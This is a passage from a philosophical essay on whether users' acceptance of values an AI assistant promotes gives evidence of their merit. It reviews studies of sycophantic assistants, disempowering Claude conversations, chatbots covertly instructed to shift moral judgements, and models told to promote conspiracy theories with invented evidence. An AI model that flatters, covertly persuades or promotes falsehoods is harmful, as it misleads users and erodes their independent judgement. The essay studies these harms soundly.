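### Power over other people

Aytac objects that the test goes wrong even where the coercion is real. In his example, a ruler discriminates against a group of outsiders, which gives everyone else a strong sense of belonging with her. Psychologists have found that people favour their own group even when the division between groups is trivial. These insiders accept her rule only because of that shared identity, which her power created, so their acceptance fails the test even though she has used no force on them.

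Aytac compares the insiders to a citizen who hears that the police have arrested a violent man and becomes careless about going out at night. The power of the police has led her into a mistake but has not coerced her. The ruler may share the insiders' bias, whereas someone who indoctrinates people usually knows what he is hiding from them.

Aytac repairs this by adding a second clause, so that acceptance doesn't count if the same power alone produced it and also acts, directly or indirectly, on the people whose acceptance is at issue. Acceptance under state censorship would still not count, because the state coerces editors and so gains the means to manipulate their readers.

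A company can create insiders too. Suppose that landlords use an assistant to screen tenants and negotiate rents. They begin to see themselves as the shrewd sort of people who use it, and they approve of the company for that reason alone. The company exercises its power over the tenants. The landlords' approval therefore passes Aytac's version of the test, which is the right result if the aim is to find out whether the company dominates landlords. But the power condition is meant to decide whether somebody's approval gives anyone a reason to trust a value. The landlords' approval gives no such reason, and Aytac agrees that the insiders form their belief in a faulty way. The power condition should therefore keep the test without the second clause, and anyone who applies it should not assume that those who fail it were coerced.

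### What user ratings can support

The published version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2026) reports three experiments that bear on how much a company can infer from its users' approval. Some of the 2,405 participants, all in the United States, imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply about it, while others discussed a real conflict of their own in a live chat. People who received flattering replies rated them higher, were more inclined to use the model again (by about 13% in the 2025 preprint), and were more convinced that they had been in the right.

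Participants in Naveed and Fain's user studies were least satisfied with the accurate assistant and trusted it less than the ordinary model (3.73 against 4.26 out of 5). Such results could be read as showing that flattering assistants produce the approval they receive.

However, the people in these experiments had only a short exchange with the assistant, which is hardly long enough to teach anyone to like being agreed with. They must have had most of that preference already. Approval would therefore be a poor guide to quality even if the assistant had never changed anyone's preferences.

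A small version of the instructors' circle can still occur within one conversation. A woman describes a quarrel, and the assistant tells her that she was right. She becomes more certain of it and concludes that the assistant has good judgement. Her trust in the assistant then rests on its own verdict. The experiments are consistent with this, but people may also rate agreement highly because it is pleasant. Researchers could help to separate the two explanations by showing participants that the assistant had also told the other person in the quarrel that they were right. A participant who still enjoyed the reply but no longer trusted it would have been reasoning in a circle.

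People's stated reasons for choosing an assistant also limit what a company can claim. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, many people who chose the sycophantic assistant did so because they felt understood, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. A company that cited their choice as proof of good advice would be misreporting their reasons.

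Some users apply something like Williams's test to themselves. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines what people write about flattery by ChatGPT. In about 1.29% of the discussions, users reported that it had damaged their trust, since feedback from a system that validates any position means nothing. Some who realised that their confidence rested on flattery lost motivation and began to doubt their work. Others defended the validation by comparing it to established principles of psychotherapy. People who write about flattery are probably more alert to it than most users, so the percentage is weak evidence about users in general. But the defenders' approval counts for more than that of survey respondents who believe the assistant weighed their plans, because the defenders know what the assistant does and have a reason for wanting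 it.

### Influence in real conversations

Experiments show what an assistant can do to people, and *Who's in Charge?* estimates how often the danger arises in ordinary use. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out conversations with no bearing on the subject, such as purely technical ones. A stronger Claude model then rated the rest, from "none" to "severe", for three kinds of potential harm:

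- The user may form distorted beliefs about reality.
- The user hands over moral judgements to the assistant.
- The user hands over actions that ought to express her own values, such as writing to a partner.

The study calls this "disempowerment potential", because a conversation usually doesn't show whether the harm occurred. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, the study notes, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. Severe forms of the other two were rarer, though each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. If moderate cases are included, at least one of the three appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development.

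The conversations about moral judgement bear most directly on the power condition. Users asked whether they were wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them, and the assistant replied with verdicts such as "toxic" or "narcissistic". The users almost always asked for these verdicts and rarely disputed them. Such deference doesn't by itself make the influence illegitimate. People also defer to doctors, often sensibly, and the study does not treat deference alone as a harm. But a user who relies on the assistant for all her judgements will find it hard to judge the assistant independently.

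The researchers looked for signs in the conversation that harm had actually occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users had sent messages that the assistant drafted and then said things like "it wasn't me". The researchers detected no cases of distorted value judgements.

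This zero is much less reassuring than it looks, because a case counted only if the user recognised that a judgement wasn't really hers and told the assistant so in the same conversation. Someone who has gradually taken on the assistant's values has nothing to report. The study acknowledges this and compares such users to people who lose themselves in a relationship and realise it only years later.

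Its findings on distorted beliefs suggest that counting regrets could miss many cases. Most users who had adopted such beliefs kept them. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with signs of adopted false beliefs received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Conversations with signs of distorted actions or value judgements received a much smaller share, probably because the signs often included regret. People tend to complain once an influence has worn off, so complaints are a poor measure of lasting influence.

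Suppose two assistants each change the values of 100 people, and 20 of the first assistant's users regret the change, but only two of the second's do. The second assistant may have changed people for the better, or it may have changed them so thoroughly that they can't see what they lost. A company that trained its assistant to minimise regret could succeed by leaving people's values alone, by improving them, or by making every change permanent. An absence of regret isn't suspicious in itself, because people who have learnt something useful don't regret it either. Telling these cases apart requires evidence beyond what the users now think.

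Ratings would not correct the problem. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms also received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The researchers then tested a preference model, which scores answers during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 prompts chosen because they tended to draw out disempowering answers. Picking the answers that the model scored highest did not make disempowering answers much more or less common.

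### When the assistant has shaped the standards too

In that study, Claude rated conversations with Claude. The researchers compared its ratings with human ones and found that over 95% were within one level, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. They acknowledge that their classifiers make mistakes. But using Claude as the rater illustrates a difficulty that could affect anyone who applies the power condition. A user has to decide whether she has independent reasons to approve of her assistant, but the assistant may have shaped her idea of a good reason. If she checks that idea against some further standard, the assistant may have shaped that standard too.

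Williams started from people's current beliefs and imagined them criticising those beliefs step by step, rather than looking for a standard that nobody had influenced. The people in his example can escape the circle if their instructors did not teach them everything they know. The regress is fatal only if a single power has shaped every standard a person could use. In practice, a company needs judges whose standards its assistant did not form, and it can look for them in several places.

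People who have hardly used an assistant are the obvious judges. Their standards came from elsewhere, and they can compare what the assistant told a user about a quarrel with what they would have told her. But some of them avoid assistants out of dislike, and others have friends who pass on what their assistants told them. They may also be unable to appreciate a real improvement. As more people grow up with assistants, there will be fewer such judges, so a company that wants their opinion should ask soon.

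Users can also write down their own standards before they begin. Suppose a woman writes that she wants to quarrel less with her sister and keep her old friends. No later conversation can alter that record. It shouldn't bind her, because she might have been wrong when she wrote it. But if she has since lost those friends and thinks it doesn't matter, she can at least see from the record that there is a change to explain.

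It matters who keeps the record of a user's past views. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, proposes personalised AI advisors that reason with their users and confront them with gaps between their stated values, the values they aspire to and their behaviour. Lang expects this joint reasoning to protect users from "value hijacking". Queloz replied the same year in a commentary, which Lang (2026) quotes in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*. Queloz warns that in a dispute about what a user really values, the advisor can always tell her that she felt differently on 132 earlier occasions and that her present view is an outlier. This doesn't make the advisor right, but she may find its superhuman memory hard to resist.

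Lang answers that strong evidence ought to be hard to resist. If thirty friends and relatives told her the same thing, or she found the same pattern in her own diary, she should take it seriously. Lang is right about the weight of evidence, but thirty friends would have noticed different things and formed their opinions differently, whereas one developer determined how the advisor selects and interprets its 132 occasions.

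Lang's design restricts outside interference, because after the advisor is paired with a user, it takes in information only from her. But Lang says the design also needs a built-in theory of how people's values change. The user doesn't choose this theory, and it will affect whether the advisor treats her new view as a lapse or as growth. Lang suggests that developers might disclose such commitments. Disclosure would help, but a diary that she writes and rereads herself doesn't depend on a developer's theory.

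As a third check, a user can describe her quarrel to another company's assistant. Disagreement between the two assistants is informative, but agreement is weaker evidence because rival assistants can share a fault. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* compares eleven models from seven developers with human judgement. When given online forum posts whose readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of cases on average. *Who's in Charge?* describes users with grandiose beliefs about their cosmic importance who often cited the responses of other companies' chatbots as further evidence.

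None of these checks requires a judge who has escaped every influence, and neither does public contestation, in which people with different interests and experiences can challenge how an assistant works. Queloz makes it one of three political limits on personalised advisors in his commentary. He draws on Shklar, who thought that liberal societies should put preventing the worst evils ahead of achieving the greatest good:

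- Protecting users from domination takes priority over helping them fulfil their aspirations.
- The public must be able to contest the norms by which advisors operate.
- Advisors must recognise that some burdens are civic and should not become private projects of self-improvement.

Lang accepts the first two, with reservations about how much democratic control Queloz has in mind. Lang rejects the third because an advisor that pushed a political outlook on its user would no longer be personalised. But an advisor can respect the third limit without choosing anyone's politics. Suppose a nurse on an understaffed ward asks for help with exhaustion. The advisor can suggest ways to rest and also mention that understaffing may be exhausting her colleagues too, so that she can decide whether to raise it with them. If each nurse hears only about her own resilience, they may never compare what their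 advisors have told them, and so never notice that the same system has been shaping them all.

Williams said that who has to be satisfied that a power is legitimate is a political question. As Newey quotes him, his answer included a substantial number of the people, and perhaps influential critics and young people who need to understand what is happening. Newey thinks that political life constantly reopens such questions without definitively settling them. This will disappoint a company that wants its legitimacy certified, but it suits users reasonably well, because a dispute that stays open can still change how the company trains its next assistant. For that to happen, critics need access to the company's records and to people who stopped using the assistant, and somebody outside the company has to be able to make it respond. Critics should also read the original complaints, because a summary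 by the company's assistant would give the power under dispute control over the evidence.

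## Whether the process would have produced the opposite value as easily

A user can have her own reasons for holding a value and still wonder whether the same assistant could have persuaded her of the opposite. If it could have done so just as easily, her acceptance is no evidence that the value is the better of the two. The sensitivity condition therefore requires that a process be more likely to produce a value that has merit than one that lacks it. The Napoleon pill fails this condition completely, since it would produce the same belief about the battle whoever had won.

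Sensitivity in Sinclair's sense applies to a single judgement, which is sensitive if the person would not have made it had it been false. This test is hard to apply to values. If kindness is good, it is probably not good by accident, and nobody can say what people would have valued in a world where it was bad. The condition avoids this problem by comparing the many values a process could produce, some with merit and some without. It also allows for a process that sometimes makes mistakes.

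### How much acceptance is worth

If 100 of the 200 values that an assistant might promote have merit, a value picked at random has a 50% chance of having merit. Suppose users come to accept 80% of the values with merit and 30% of the others. They then accept 80 values with merit and 30 without, so an accepted value has about a 73% chance of having merit, and their acceptance is evidence of merit. If they accept 80% of both kinds, 80 of the 160 accepted values have merit, and the chance is still 50%.

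The general rule is

odds of merit after acceptance = odds before × (rate of acceptance with merit ÷ rate without).

How strongly users' acceptance of a value supports its merit depends only on the ratio between the rates at which they accept good and bad values. Acceptance is the same evidence when an assistant rarely convinces anyone, with rates of 8% and 3%, as when the rates are 80% and 30%. On this condition alone, gentle influence is therefore no more trustworthy than strong influence. The probability that an accepted value has merit also depends on the starting odds. At rates of 80% and 30%, acceptance raises a 10% chance of merit to about 23%. If users accept bad values more readily than good ones, their acceptance counts against a value.

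Merit can affect the outcome at two points. The developer may choose good values to promote, and users may accept good values more readily than bad ones. Take two opposite values, one better than the other. Let *d* be the chance that the developer promotes the better one, and let *a* and *b* be the rates at which users accept the better and the worse one when the assistant promotes it. The probability that an accepted value is the better one is then

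*da* / (*da* + (1 − *d*)*b*).

If the developer chooses by tossing a coin, *d* is 0.5, and rates of 80% and 30% again give 73%. If users accept whatever the assistant promotes, *a* equals *b* and the expression reduces to *d*, so the result depends entirely on the developer's judgement. A wise developer could still give users good values this way, but users would need other evidence of its wisdom, because their own acceptance would provide none.

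### How finely to describe the process

The hypothetical company seems to fail the condition in both versions. If its process is simply "training on ratings", it can leave users liking either frank correction or agreement, so it supports neither value.

Only the frank users' ratings depended on something relevant to the merit of what they came to value. Some of these users found out whether the corrections were right, when a builder confirmed that a wall was load-bearing or a bank refused a payment. They would have stopped rating the corrections highly if the corrections had kept turning out wrong. The agreeable users would have given the same ratings whether their plans were good or bad.

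The reliability of a process depends on how broadly or narrowly one describes it, which philosophers call the generality problem. A company could exploit this by choosing a description so narrow that it covers only the values that turned out well. Cheating is harder if the company must settle the description before it sees the results, and if the same description must cover other values the process produces.

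### What merit could mean

These calculations do not specify what makes a value good. Dale and Saad distinguish stance-independent views, on which the basic moral facts hold whatever attitudes people have, from stance-dependent views, on which those facts depend on people's attitudes. On stance-independent views, the two rates have a clear meaning, although nobody can directly count the values with merit.

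The second kind of view might seem to make the condition pointless. Dale and Saad compare morality with etiquette. Showing that a rule of etiquette arose by accident doesn't debunk it, because our attitudes determine what good manners are, and different attitudes would have made different manners correct. If merit worked the same way, any value that users accepted would have merit, so even an assistant that won them over by flattery would fully satisfy the condition.

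Few defenders of stance-dependent views would accept that, since, as Dale and Saad point out, such views are under pressure to allow for moral error and progress. In a more typical version they discuss, the moral facts depend on the stances people would reach after reflection with full information. Their example is a person who believes that wasting food is always wrong. If reflection on certain facts about evolution would eliminate that belief, then evidence for those facts is evidence against the belief. A value's origin can therefore count against it even when our attitudes determine what is right.

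This version also retains the sensitivity condition, which requires the process to be more likely to produce values that people would keep after informed reflection than values they would drop. A researcher can estimate, at least roughly, whether a process meets this condition by giving people the relevant facts and time to think.

But the process may also change the stances from which reflection starts. If an assistant had reshaped all of a user's moral stances, almost anything it taught her might survive her reflection. A designer should therefore start from the stances people held before they used the assistant, or from both the earlier and later ones, and be more cautious where the two lead to different results.

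### Moving moral ratings up and down

Researchers can't observe merit directly, but they can test whether an assistant moves people in whichever direction it is instructed to. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate the immorality of eight acts from 1 to 9. The acts included a manager promoting a relative who performs badly and a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler. After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. The chatbot discussed the act in four of the eight rounds and a neutral topic, such as cats and dogs, in the other four. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all the acts again.

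The chatbot had instructions to lower any rating above 5 and raise any rating below 5, using questions and comparisons, without revealing its aim. At exactly 5 it chose a direction at random. The average ratings, for the 26 people at the follow-up whom it had tried to move in both directions, were:

| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
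| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Neutral topic | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Among all 47 people who returned, the average in the lenient direction fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81. Teng and colleagues write that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but the further changes after the first day were not statistically significant. The chatbot had less influence on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers. Those ratings shifted overall just after the conversations, but the shift had disappeared two weeks later.

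People's ratings became both stricter and more lenient after conversations with the same chatbot, but regression to the mean could explain this apparent failure of sensitivity. The starting rating determined the direction, so both shifts ran towards the middle of the scale. Ratings can move that way without any persuasion, because people who happen to give an extreme answer once tend to give a less extreme one the next time. The flat average for the neutral conversations doesn't rule this out, since high ratings that drifted down and low ratings that drifted up would cancel out.

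Teng and colleagues checked for regression by splitting the ratings from the neutral rounds into those above and below 5. Just after the conversations, only the ratings the chatbot had argued about had moved, so regression does not explain the immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, the high ratings from the neutral rounds also fell, while those the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but the gap between the two groups of initially high ratings narrowed, so the lasting effect is less certain than the immediate one.

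People may also have had good reason to become more moderate. Someone who had judged the manager harshly might learn something from spending five minutes on the pressures he was under, and someone who was untroubled by the ruler might learn something from thinking about the student. To test whether the chatbot could lead people to either view, researchers would have to push people with the same initial opinion of the same act in opposite directions. This experiment did that only for initial ratings of exactly 5.

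The claim that participants were unaware of the influence is weaker still. Teng and colleagues infer it because participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. But participants could have liked the persuasive chatbot and found it convincing while knowing that it was trying to influence them.

### Opposite arguments about the same dilemma

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly chose which moral approach an AI would argue from. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that argued either from moral rules or from overall consequences, and then judged them again. Some dilemmas described a harmful act that would do more good than harm, and others a similar act that would not. Comparing a person's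 answers to the two kinds let Lyu and colleagues estimate separately how much weight that person gave to rules and to consequences.

Each version strengthened the inclination it argued for and left the other about the same. Immediately afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their inclination towards rules and by 0.98 in that towards consequences. Two weeks later, when people judged the dilemmas alone again, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Participants may have remembered some of their earlier answers, since the dilemmas were the same. A second experiment, with 274 people, suggests that the change extended beyond those dilemmas. The stronger inclination towards rules was associated with lower support for ten of eleven proposed new policies, which ranged from legal euthanasia to compulsory military service.

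An assistant's ability to strengthen either inclination about equally well shows that it is insensitive to merit only if one of the two moral theories has better support than the other. Philosophers have argued about these theories for centuries without agreeing, and if the arguments on both sides are equally good, a process perfectly sensitive to merit would also strengthen both inclinations equally.

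An earlier experiment provides more direct evidence of insensitivity, because it varied whether people received any argument at all. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked 1,269 people whether it would be right to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Participants first read advice for or against pushing him. When the advice came from ChatGPT and included an argument, 70% followed the advice to push and 73% followed the advice not to. Without the argument, 77% followed the advice in each direction. In the formula, *a* and *b* are then equal, so a person who finds herself agreeing with such advice has learnt nothing about whether it is right.

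Adding reasons to the advice made no significant difference, so their quality can't have mattered much. The results were similar when the advice was attributed to a "moral advisor" with no mention of ChatGPT, so people's readiness to follow advice was not specific to chatbots. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a painful dilemma welcome any advice that relieves them of it. That explanation may not extend to values people have lived by for years, and the participants read only one short text.

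### A shift that nobody chose

In these experiments, the researchers decided which way to push people. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) instead studied assistants instructed to help people think without recommending anything. Two hundred US adults wrote advice on three real dilemmas posted online. One concerned a better-paid job in another city and a partner who liked where they lived. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read a fixed list of AI-written considerations. After each dilemma, everyone answered a questionnaire about their values.

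The questionnaire measures how much weight people give to personal concerns, such as achievement and independence, compared with social ones, such as tradition and the welfare of others. On a six-point scale, people who had talked to an assistant moved 0.31 to 0.43 points further towards personal concerns than those who had only read the list. All three assistants moved people in nearly the same direction. By the third dilemma, for which nobody used AI, the difference had disappeared. People's opinions of their assistant did not predict how far they moved, which is another reason to doubt that likeability ratings show whether an assistant has influenced anyone.

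Both sides of each dilemma were defensible, and Rahman and colleagues did not judge which advice was better, so their results don't show whether the shift was an improvement. The shift might help people who neglect themselves and make matters worse for people who neglect everyone else. An assistant that leads both groups to give personal concerns more weight would fail the sensitivity condition, even though nobody had chosen that direction. Part of the effect may also come from extra time to think, since the conversations took nearly four minutes longer than the reading.

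A shift that fades so quickly can still have lasting consequences. The person may make her decision or rate the conversation before it fades, and the company may train its next model on that rating.

### Whether persuasion depends on accurate evidence

In other experiments, evidence clearly matters. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had people who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with an AI that argued against it. Their belief fell by an average of 10.9 points on a 100-point scale, but by only 3.8 points when the AI was told to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments. Shortening the AI's replies, calling the conversation a debate or telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, though the experiment could have detected only large ones. (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports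 that such a warning does reduce persuasion.) In a second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after the usual conversation and by 1.4 after a conversation about something unrelated.

But the AI in those experiments always argued against the conspiracy theory, which is usually the side with the better evidence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. With the ordinary version, the figures were 11.9 and 12.9. The difference in size between the rise and the fall was not significant in either case, even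 though a fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false. Very large changes, however, were more common when the AI made a strong argument against the theory. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points away from the theory, while 7% moved that far towards it.

The result is similar for questions with known answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss questions about science, logic and probability with an assistant that argued for an assigned answer. The last question was one the student had felt unsure about, and the assistant always disagreed with the student's first answer to it. The assistant persuaded the student 76% of the time when it was right and 82% of the time when it was wrong, a difference that was not significant. If the assistant had been equally likely to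 be right or wrong, a student who changed her mind would have had about a 48% chance of being right. Over four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that correct answers had an advantage over wrong ones only when people were already very confident.

The students did learn to discount an assistant that kept being wrong when they saw the correct answer after each conversation. Without that feedback, a consistently wrong assistant persuaded people 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38%. Feedback on values is usually slow or missing, so someone who asks whether she owes her brother an apology is much less able to judge the answer than the frank users, who later discovered that a correction had saved them money.

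One likely explanation is that people respond to the amount of apparent evidence and can't check most of it during a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, for humans and AI alike. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found no sign that inaccurate claims were more persuasive after controlling for the total number of claims. A false claim may therefore persuade no better than a true one but still add to the total, so developers who train for persuasion have reason to worry about accuracy. In earlier experiments cited by *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 62% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions.

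Telling an AI to use only accurate and truthful arguments can restore much of the better side's advantage. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues did this in their third experiment, arguing for a conspiracy theory raised belief by 4.6 points, while arguing against one still lowered it by 11.0. In about 15% of the conversations where the AI was supposed to defend a theory, it did not, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out accurate facts. When it did defend the theory, it persuaded people less than before, though it could still mislead them by selecting true statements and leaving out the context.

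Developers' safeguards can have the same effect. When the researchers told four leading models of the time to promote conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories, and participants' belief in them fell by 14.0 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. The participants had no special ability to resist bad arguments, so whether the better side gained more depended mainly on how the developer had built and instructed the model. This is encouraging for designers, but it has a limit when the dispute is about values, such as privacy against openness, because each side may be able to make its whole case with true statements.

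### A test with opposed instructions

A company could adapt the conspiracy experiments to test its own process.

1. It lists pairs of opposite values, each tied to a situation. For example, a person about to put her savings into a café could value hearing what is wrong with her plan or value having people back it.
2. People who have hardly used the assistant study each pair, with the relevant facts and plenty of time, and decide which side has better support. The company records their decisions before the test, and includes some pairs that they consider evenly balanced.
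3. The company recruits people who are undecided and assigns each of them at random to one of two copies of the assistant. The copies argue for opposite sides but match in model, tone, length, number of claims and instructions about accuracy. A further group discusses something unrelated.
4. Researchers measure what people value before the conversation, just after it and several weeks later. They also ask people directly whether they noticed an attempt to persuade them.
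5. Researchers compare the average gain for the better-supported sides with the average gain for the others.

This design corrects the main weakness of the experiment by Teng and colleagues, because the direction is assigned at random and both copies argue about the same situation. It also avoids the difficulty in interpreting Lyu and colleagues' results, because which side is better is decided in advance. The evenly balanced pairs serve as a check, since a much larger gain for one side could mean that the copies are poorly matched or that the judges missed something.

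The judges are the weakest part of the test, because the test measures whether the process favours what they favour and so repeats any mistake they share. If merit is what survives informed reflection, a careful panel comes fairly close to measuring it, but if moral facts are independent of our attitudes, the panel's decision is only evidence about those facts. The company can reduce the problem by including easy cases, such as whether to break a promise to a friend to save two minutes. An assistant that can talk people into either answer to that question is unlikely to lead them reliably to the better answer on harder ones.

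### How to read the result

If both sides gain equally, the first thing to check is whether the test was large enough to detect a difference. Detecting a gap between acceptance rates of 80% and 70%, with 80% power at the usual significance level, takes about 290 people on each side. Detecting a gap between 80% and 30% takes about twenty. The first experiment by Jones and colleagues used 120 conversations for its main comparison between true and false answers, so it could easily have missed a modest advantage for the truth.

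A null result in a large enough test would mean that conversation with this assistant does not help people tell better values from worse ones, so their acceptance of a value would not be evidence for or against it. The value might still serve an old need or have support from people's experience outside the conversation. The company would have to stop citing acceptance and explain how it decides which values its assistant promotes, because *d* would be the only part of the formula that could still make a difference.

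If the better-supported sides gain more, acceptance counts as evidence, and the two rates show how much. Rates of 60% and 40%, for instance, would raise a 50% chance to 60%. The company would still need to find out where the advantage came from, because the better-supported side may simply be the more familiar one. It can check this by including pairs in which the popular view has weaker support.

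The assistant may also have refused to argue for the worse side, or argued for it half-heartedly. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues therefore analysed their results both for all conversations and for only those in which the AI followed its instructions. The first analysis measures the assistant as people would meet it, and the second comes closer to measuring what people themselves contribute. If the better side has an advantage only in the first, that advantage comes from the developer's safeguards, and users depend on the developer to choose them well and keep them in place. If the advantage also appears in the second, users have some reason to trust their own judgement in these conversations.

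Even then, the advantage may not survive the next round of training. In the first two conspiracy experiments, people rated the AI that argued for the theory higher on argument quality than the AI that argued against it. A company that trained on such ratings could reward the worse side even though the better side had persuaded people just as well. It should therefore train a new version on the ratings from the test, then repeat the test to see whether the better-supported sides still gain more.

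## How existing processes and proposals meet the four conditions

Much of the evidence needed to assess the four conditions is available only while a process is running, so a company that wants to know whether its history supports the values that resulted has to start keeping records before it has any users.

### What to record

| Record | Conditions it serves | Practical difficulty and privacy cost |
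|---|---|---|
| Needs and values that people stated before using the assistant | Need, transition | Cheap to collect from new users, but too late for existing ones. Users can keep their own copies. |
| What the assistant said, and its instructions | Power, sensitivity | Conversations often contain secrets, including other people's. The instructions cost users no privacy. |
| Who gained from the change | Power | The company's accounts contain most of this, at almost no cost in privacy. |
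| Which alternatives people saw | Need, power | The company has to ask about users' friends, habits and other products. |
| Later judgements by people who know the history | Transition, sensitivity | Researchers have to contact people again after months or years. |

Asking people about their preferences can easily distort the first record. Kanwal and Tran review research showing that people often form a preference while answering a question about it. For example, they favour a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate than when they read its mortality rate, even when the two rates are equivalent. A company should therefore keep its exact questions, repeat them later, and put them to a comparison group that doesn't use the assistant. It should also ask people to describe a recent choice, since "I value honesty" can mean many different things.

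An audit of the social network X illustrates why a model's instructions matter. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) examines "Explain this post", a feature that uses the model Grok to put posts in context. The explanations of posts about abortion leaned pro-life, and the researchers traced this to one component of X's prompt for Grok. Someone who read only the explanations could have noticed the lean but could not have identified its source.

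*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports that a small proportion of AI agents in a group can speed up agreement without changing what people agree on, while larger proportions affect the outcome differently. An outsider who sees only the outcome may be unable to tell a consensus that agents influenced from one that people reached alone.

Privacy limits what researchers can learn from conversations. *Who's in Charge?* used Clio, a tool that has AI models sort and summarise conversations so that nobody needs to read the originals. Privacy restrictions confined the study to single conversations. Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, the study had to use ones that users had rated to look back over a year. These methods can show what happens in one conversation, but they can't follow a person's values for two years.

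A company could instead ask a few thousand volunteers to let researchers link their conversations with repeated questionnaires. Volunteers may differ from other users, and they can't consent on behalf of a sister or husband they talk about. But this would intrude on privacy much less than keeping everyone's conversations indefinitely. Privacy is also no reason for a company to withhold its own instructions and accounts.

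### Self-determination as a rival standard

A company would need fewer records if it only had to show that users had directed the change themselves. Ammann's series of posts, *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, proposes a similar standard. It argues that AI systems should not cause illegitimate changes in people's values or prevent legitimate ones, and that legitimacy depends largely on how far the person directs the change and can slow, stop or redirect it.

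Ammann describes three people who come to love jazz. The first suspects that he is missing something and spends weeks listening attentively. The second joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. The third watches whatever videos a recommender system serves. Ammann calls the first change legitimate, the second illegitimate and the third something in between, without deciding whether jazz is worth loving.

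The self-determination standard concerns whether the process respected the person. It overlaps with the power condition, but it can give a different result from the four conditions together, which concern whether a value's history gives anyone a reason to trust it. A woman may deliberately choose an agreeable assistant, remain free to change it, and still come to value automatic agreement that serves her badly. An office worker whose employer imposed a frank assistant had little say, yet he may have excellent reasons for valuing the correction he now gets. A company should want to know whether a process meets both standards, so it should also record whether users could adjust the assistant or stop using it.

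Ammann's warning about preventing change affects how a company should use its records. One danger is what Ammann, following the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, calls "value collapse". When people turn a value into an explicit measure, they tend to stop noticing what the measure leaves out. A school that concentrates on grades may neglect curiosity. A manager who lets software screen job applicants by the firm's existing criteria may never meet a candidate who would have changed her mind about what the job requires.

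An assistant that treated a user's first questionnaire as a complete list of her values could hold her back in the same way. The company should keep her early answers as evidence for judging a later change, but it shouldn't train the assistant to preserve the values they express.

### Constraints on how an AI may move preferences

Kanwal and Tran's Constructive Alignment limits the preference change itself. It divides preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. At time *t*, a person has preferences θₜ and faces a situation *s*ₜ, which combines the state of the world with her beliefs about it. The AI's actions can alter all of these, as can the way its designers make it present things. A trajectory, τ, is a complete history from time 0 to time *T*. The AI should pursue its best estimate of the person's well-being over the whole trajectory, but only in ways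 that satisfy five constraints.

The first constraint, inner coherence, limits conflict between the layers:

*J*_coh(τ) = Σ γᵗ *D*_coh(θₜ, *s*ₜ) ≤ ε_coh, summed from *t* = 0 to *T*.

Here *D*_coh measures how strongly the layers conflict over what to do, γ can give less weight to later conflict, and ε_coh is the most conflict the designers will tolerate.

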